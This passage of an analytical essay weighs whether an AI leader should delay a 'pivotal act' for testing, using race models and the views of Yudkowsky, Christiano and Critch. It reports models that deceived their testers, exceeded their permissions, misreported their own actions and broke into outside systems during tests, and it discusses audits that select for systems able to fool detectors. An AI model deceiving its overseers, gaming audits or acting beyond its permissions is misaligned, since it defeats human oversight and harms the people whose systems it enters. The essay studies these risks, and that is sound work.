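A system too weak to defeat its developers can presumably tell that it has no real chance. Yudkowsky thinks an AI will first seriously consider trying when it expects to win. Developers can stage a similar opportunity for a weak AI and train it to behave, but he expects that training to produce patches that break in a far more intelligent system. The situation would also be new to the staff, and their own methods might fail.

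He also worries about the order in which problems appear. If the system starts deliberately deceiving its developers neither unusually early nor unusually late compared with other problems, about half of the problems will appear after that, when the developers can no longer trust what they see. They could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them realistically and find solutions that still held in the stronger system.

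A sudden gain in capability could make several of these problems appear together. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for most of our history our desires helped us do that fairly well. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people invented contraception and much else that their ancestors had never encountered, and many of those desires stopped leading to more descendants.

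He thinks checking the AI's plan instead of its character wouldn't solve this either. A plan for a pivotal act would rely on facts that people don't know, so they couldn't work out all the plan's effects.

#### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can't learn much about it beforehand. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Researchers can already experiment on small models that fail in instructive ways, and test their methods against still-unmet standards for understanding a network's internal workings.

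He thinks developers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of any other problems, but once they solve it, they can see the later problems accurately. So he thinks deception's ability to hide other problems adds little to the danger beyond the difficulty of solving deception itself.

Christiano also sees no need for a great leap from safe training to dangerous use, because developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable. He considers animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection, since breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely have those traits across the range of abilities people have now, though the breeding might fail at far greater abilities.

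Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. People usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to, but in this case nothing would force companies to solve alignment before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

#### What pessimism does to the calculation

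Yudkowsky's pessimism supports step 6 less than it seems to. The rule for when to stop testing depends on the *proportional* gain in the chance of success, and when that chance is small, even a small improvement is a large proportional gain. If an untested system has a 1 per cent chance of working and each month of verification adds one percentage point, the chance initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a month. Acting at once would be right only if the hazard were higher than that.

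Step 6 works only if testing is nearly useless and the untested system has a decent chance of working. It is hard to believe both, because the leader would need a reason for confidence other than tests. It might have one if it had learned almost everything it could from weaker models before the window opened. Acting promptly would then be reasonable, but mainly because the leader had already done most of its verification.

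If testing teaches nothing and the untested system is almost certain to kill everyone, launching it only brings the disaster forward.

### What do today's tests catch?

Tests of current models do find serious faults. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

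Before the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Jain said it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

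This is evidence for both sides. The tests caught the fault before release, so verification gave OpenAI information it needed. But the more capable model was less trustworthy than its predecessor, so good results for one version were a poor guide to the next. The episode also can't show how often tests miss a fault, because a model that successfully deceives its testers will pass. There is some reason to worry about this, since recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

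#### Does finding a fault help to fix it?

Yudkowsky points out that a developer can know a system is planning to kill people without knowing how to build one that isn't. The developer can sometimes still make progress by trying again. Anthropic described a procedure in 2025 in which it audits a model during training with several methods at once, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If it sees signs of misalignment, it tries to identify the cause quickly, rewinds the later part of training and tries again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plans.

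Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of attempts produce an aligned system, and that the audit passes all of these and catches 80 per cent of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 aligned systems and 14 misaligned ones would pass. A developer that retrains until a system passes would therefore end up with an aligned one 68 per cent of the time, after a little over two attempts on average.

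Repeated attempts risk favouring systems that are good at fooling the audit. Yudkowsky argues that training against any detector of bad intentions partly removes the intentions and partly makes them harder to detect. If the audit in the example caught only 40 per cent of misaligned systems, the system that finally passed would be aligned 42 per cent of the time. The value of another month of testing therefore depends heavily on whether the developer has kept some of its tests out of training.

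### How long does testing take?

For commercial models, the public dates suggest weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

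That question alone took at least two weeks to settle. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September and shelved its successor that same month. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Verifying a system for a pivotal act would presumably take much longer than this, because the company couldn't correct its mistakes afterwards or learn from millions of users, as it can with a product.

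OpenAI has acknowledged that current practice is far from that standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an aspiration and says such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Yudkowsky distrusts tests on weaker systems for a similar reason.

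#### The risk of testing itself

The model above assumes that a system is harmless while the leader tests it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing during internal deployment, after research in closed environments and before release to the public. With a system that could end the world, the company would be using the AI before it had finished checking it. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests.

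If testing carries a risk of catastrophe, the leader should add that risk to the hazard from followers. At 10 per cent a month, the best time for an instant act in the example moves from month 6 to about month 3½, and the chance of success falls to 40 per cent. This probably overstates the risk of waiting, because a system that would escape from a test would most likely have failed at the act too, so launching it early wouldn't have avoided the disaster.

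#### A developer that slowed down

Companies sometimes slow down for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after one of its unreleased models reached outside systems during a hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company tightened controls on closed environments, network access and permissions in its research systems. It also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

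OpenAI did this when American rivals were only weeks behind, which counts against the idea that competition always makes a leader rush. But the sacrifice was limited, since the company launched a new frontier model the following month. A leader that believed its nearest rival was about to destroy the world would be under far more pressure than one worried about losing customers.

### Plans for spending a lead

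*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who describe it as a very rough draft. The roadmap is for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, a situation they call Plan C. In this scenario, the company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk to keep their lead.

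The company keeps increasing its AI's general capability past the point where the AI starts to speed up research, until the AI is capable enough, at least in principle, to take over both AI development and the continuing safety work. The company then stops increasing general capability and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy and using it for safety research. After that, people hand the management of further progress to the AI.

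Greenblatt and Larsen favour a late pause because a stronger AI can do more safety work per month. In the earlier example, if AI labour tripled the speed of verification, using the two months available before a four-month act would give a 68 per cent chance of success, rather than 47. But the company runs a greater risk of losing control before the pause, and it has to check work by an AI it doesn't yet trust. According to the roadmap, human understanding is likely to become the limit at about this point, so a still smarter AI wouldn't speed up the research much.

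The company reserves part of its lead so that the AI has time to proceed carefully after the handover. The leader in the example follows the same reasoning when it stops testing at month 2 to leave four months for the act.

The roadmap treats stopping rivals as one of several possible endings. If the AI finds a way to align powerful systems that is easy to adopt, the company can give it to its competitors, who would have little reason to refuse. If alignment remains difficult, the company may have to stay ahead of its competitors, sabotage them, or persuade governments to restrict them. Before any of this, it can use AI to lengthen its lead, for instance by inventing better ways to check compliance with a treaty or demonstrating the dangers to governments.

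Under Plan C, the company goes ahead with incomplete evidence when the danger from other developers is greater, but it does so after spending most of its lead on safety. The plan therefore assumes a weak form of step 6. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

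The timing of a pause would change in some circumstances. A company with a large lead could pause earlier. If Chinese developers were advancing mainly by stealing American models and methods, and American companies were coordinating with each other, the American companies would lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early, because the followers would slow down too. The window would then depend on the leader's own speed, and hurrying would help the followers reach powerful AI sooner.

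The roadmap also discusses a more drastic choice, in which the leader stops improving its AI and lets others overtake it. The leader would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever took the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that company executives would allow this, and they think competitors might not use the results well. They still think people might look back on it as the obviously right decision. This choice is nearly the reverse of step 5, since the leader gives up its power to stop anyone.

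#### If a few months are not enough

Everything so far depends on how quickly the leader learns something useful from verification. Suppose it works ten times more slowly than in the example, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.9 − 0.6e^(−*t*/60). Six months of testing would raise the chance of success from 30 per cent to only 36. Ten years would raise it to 82 per cent.

A slow rate of learning therefore makes a longer window far more valuable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes what it might take to get one. In this scenario, which is a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the world is not on course to have that time (summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).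 He calls a verified deal between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of.

Yudkowsky guesses that researchers could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. They have no such textbook, so they have to discover its contents themselves.

If premise 4 is true, no agreement will provide those extra years, and the leader has only its six months. The gain from 30 per cent to 36 is small, but the leader loses nothing by waiting for it before the followers arrive. If the act is instant, the leader should therefore still use all six months before acting.

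## Does planning a pivotal act shorten the window?

The calculations so far have assumed that the leader's plans don't affect when followers catch up. But followers may change how much they spend and how many precautions they take if they expect the leader to shut them down. In the earlier example, a company with a $64 million budget was two years behind a leader spending $1,024 million, with costs falling fourfold a year. If the company learned that the leader planned to shut it down, and persuaded worried investors or a government to quadruple its budget, it would be only one year behind.

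### Critch's objection

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first lab with safe AGI to shut down all the others by force. The methods he lists include hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, mass media campaigns and threats. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project eventually would if the world let every project continue. But he thinks a lab that plans to stop the others does harm years before it acts.

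A laboratory planning a pivotal act first has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which stop wanting to work with them. Distrust then spreads inside the laboratory, where new employees with ordinary opinions start to seem like outsiders. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive would have to worry about such employees leaving with the company's AI on a thumb drive, to use it for their own idea of the greater good.

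People who leave the laboratory also tell others about the plan. Rival developers learn that the laboratory is willing to destroy their property, and may fear being hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They take more risks to build powerful AI first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. The laboratory then feels pressure to use its AI before its rivals can defend themselves or shut it down.

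Governments might intervene too. Christiano expected them to see such a company as a threat to their existence, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage projects they fear. One engineer who replied to Critch doubted that a company could prepare in secret, because even if an AI designed the machines instantly, people would still have to wait months for parts, build factories and fix faults, and somebody would reveal the plan.

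#### Do frightened rivals really hurry?

OpenAI's origins suggest that suspicion alone can bring a new competitor into the race. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). They announced OpenAI that December. In 2016, Musk complained about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The same fear later divided OpenAI. In an email quoted by Futurism, Musk's colleagues shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind but objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. The founders also had other motives, so we can't tell from the emails how much this fear mattered.

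*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the reaction on 338 people. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The experiment only weakly supports Critch's mechanism, since nobody in it threatened to shut anyone down.

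Besides shortening the window, racing gives the leader less time to learn from weaker models before the window opens. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, as *Against racing to AGI* assumes for simplicity, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI.

### Could many institutions do it together?

Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course drastically, and even that it should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. His alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. In his example, companies and governments make the internet much more secure and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if different institutions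 designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own countries.

He expects the shared version to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't alarm everybody. A developer can start by showing its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody, he said, would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. His criticism of Critch's example is fair, but a shared scheme can be more specific. MIRI's later draft treaty names the inspectors, limits and penalties.

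Other critics doubted that outsiders would help. One pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite alarming demonstrations. This critic also thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success many times more likely than aiming for a joint one, even allowing for how others would react, but gave no calculation. A year later, the critic conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping dangerous AI work.

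Events in 2026 give Critch some support. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But those tools didn't yet exist. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the obstacles to a slowdown, including fear of losing the lead to China and a stock market with roughly 40 per cent of its value tied to hopes for AI.

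#### Conditional plans

One commenter agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but proposed a norm that a well-meaning team should act if it finds itself with an AI that can stop the others. The commenter reasoned that having such an AI would be evidence that followers were close behind and that regulation had failed. Good teams would be happy for any other good team to act, so they would not have to race each other. Another commenter argued that even a 10 per cent chance of needing a pivotal act was a reason not to rule one out.

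A conditional plan avoids years of hiring people for a hostile project, which answers part of Critch's objection. But rivals would still know about the norm, and each would have to trust the others' idea of a good team. Developers easily conclude that they are the careful ones. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The complaint wasn't about a pivotal act, but it suggests that this belief can speed up a race and lead staff to resign even when no one plans an attack.

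### How hostility reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

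Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead:

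safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe if enmity is 0.5, but only a 30 per cent chance if enmity is 1. Higher enmity makes the runner-up more desperate to win, so it would cut more of its precautions, and the leader has to cut more of its own to stay ahead. A known plan to shut down rivals would presumably raise enmity, because it makes losing worse.

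The table applies their formulas with µ set at 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in these cases, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

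Knowing how capable each team is also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. If it knew nobody's capability, including its own, it would have to settle on a moderate level of safety.

That result depends on each team choosing its safety once, with no chance to watch the others and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium and pacing themselves is. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

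So secrecy helps in the 2013 model but does harm in the 2026 one. The later model seems closer to an industry whose companies can pause and resume, but neither firm in it can shut the other down, whereas a pivotal act would remove the loser's chance to respond.

### When does a plan to stop rivals make racing worthwhile?

An online post, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, examines this question with a game between two equally capable developers. The version here uses invented numbers. Each developer can race or hold back, and each AI built has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case both developers get −100. If neither builds an AI, both get 0. A developer gets 20 for building a safe AI first and 10 if the other does so. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

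The table shows one developer's average payoff. If both developers race and neither can stop the other, they build two AIs, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 64 per cent. If the first to finish stops the other, there is only one AI and the chance is 80 per cent. In the last row, the winner also leaves the loser worse off, with a payoff of −40 instead of 10.

| What the first to finish does | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
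|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot stop the other | 0 | −4 | −12 | −26.4 |
| Stops the other but shares the benefits | 0 | −4 | −12 | −8 |
| Stops the other and shares nothing | 0 | −4 | −52 | −28 |

If neither developer can stop the other, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does. If the winner plans to stop the loser, racing becomes the best reply to a rival that races. It yields −8 rather than −12 when the winner shares the benefits, and −28 rather than −52 when it doesn't. Holding back is still the best reply to a rival that holds back, so each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing is the better choice if a developer thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 50 per cent when the winner shares the benefits, or above about 14 per cent when it doesn't. A laboratory that plans to stop everyone else has to finish first, so its rivals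 have good reason to assume that it is racing.

Greater danger from AI would not deter a developer that is sure its rival is racing. If the winner stops the loser, the world runs the risk from one AI whether one developer races or both do, so the risk doesn't affect the developer's decision whether to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which players in a winner-takes-all race ignore a shared catastrophe however large it is. Fudenberg and Koh found that high risk could produce restraint, but the firms in their model share the market.

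The best argument for the plan, also in the table, is that if both developers are going to race anyway, stopping the second one cuts the chance of disaster from 36 per cent to 20. One of Critch's critics argued that companies already have so many reasons to race that an intention to stop rivals hardly adds to them. If so, the plan does little to encourage racing and prevents the risk from the second developer. But the plan may end any restraint that is still possible. The example also leaves out the extra shortcuts that hostile racers take, which could cancel the 16-point reduction.

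### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers with the same good intentions can still act too soon. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take, on their own, an action that affects everyone. They all want the best for the world, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. The most optimistic member decides whether the action happens, so the chance that someone takes a harmful action by mistake grows with the number of members, just as the chance of a catastrophe grew with the number of developers in the earlier formula.

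Suppose a pivotal act now would lower humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and developers' estimates of the effect follow a bell curve around the true effect, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each developer has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the act would help. With four developers, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

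The same thing happens with timing. In the earlier example of an instant act, the best moment was month 6, when the act had a 68 per cent chance of success. If five developers each misjudge the best moment by about two months, the earliest of them will act in month 3 or 4 on average, with about a 57 per cent chance of success.

A leader doesn't face the unilateralist's curse if nobody else can act. But frontier companies have recently matched each other within weeks. A developer that overestimates the safety of its AI will finish testing sooner, so the first to act is likely to be overconfident.

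Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that also involved fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, voting or letting one body decide. Even without talking to each other, they can leave a margin for error. In one simple case with four agents, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the example, a developer would need to expect a gain of at least 10 points before acting, and the chance of a mistaken act would fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

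The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block a good plan. This is a problem for Critch's shared process. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. But a failed pivotal act differs from a bad leak in that society might not survive to learn from it.

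### How much time would a successful act buy?

Burning every GPU once might gain little time. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the factories keep to their planned output, they would replace the whole stock in one year. Destroying the factories as well could gain a decade or more, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long it would take to rebuild a dismantled chip industry. Governments would start rebuilding at once, as one of Critch's commenters pointed out, and would treat the laboratory as an enemy. To keep them from ever rebuilding, the laboratory would need something close to a world government. A delay of a few years or decades doesn't count as pivotal in the strict sense, as *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains.

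People might still be in a hurry after permanently removing the threat from every rival. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* starts from very favourable assumptions. A group of people with artificially enhanced minds builds a limited AI that uploads them into computers and removes all danger from competitors. This gives them unlimited time to decide what goals to give a second AI, which will govern the future. The most recently enhanced members then discover that the enhancement has changed their values. The rest of the group can vote to exclude them if it finds out, so they have a reason to push for an early launch, even if nobody has studied the proposed goals properly. They may persuade the others because they are the most capable people in the group.

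Ordinary politics could have the same effect. Suppose launching the second AI requires a two-thirds vote, and 70 per cent of voters favour one set of goals. If their share falls by one point a year, they have a little over three years before they lose the power to launch it. They may decide that an undiscovered flaw in their goals is a smaller risk than letting other people choose.

These stories were constructed to show that such pressure is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. The changed members might confess, and a majority might prefer to wait. A laboratory that had just overpowered the world would probably face worse disputes, though, since its own staff would disagree about what to do next and nearly everyone outside would want a say. It could reduce the pressure by settling beforehand who would decide and how. But outsiders would have little reason to accept those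 rules unless they had helped write them, and involving them would reveal the plan.
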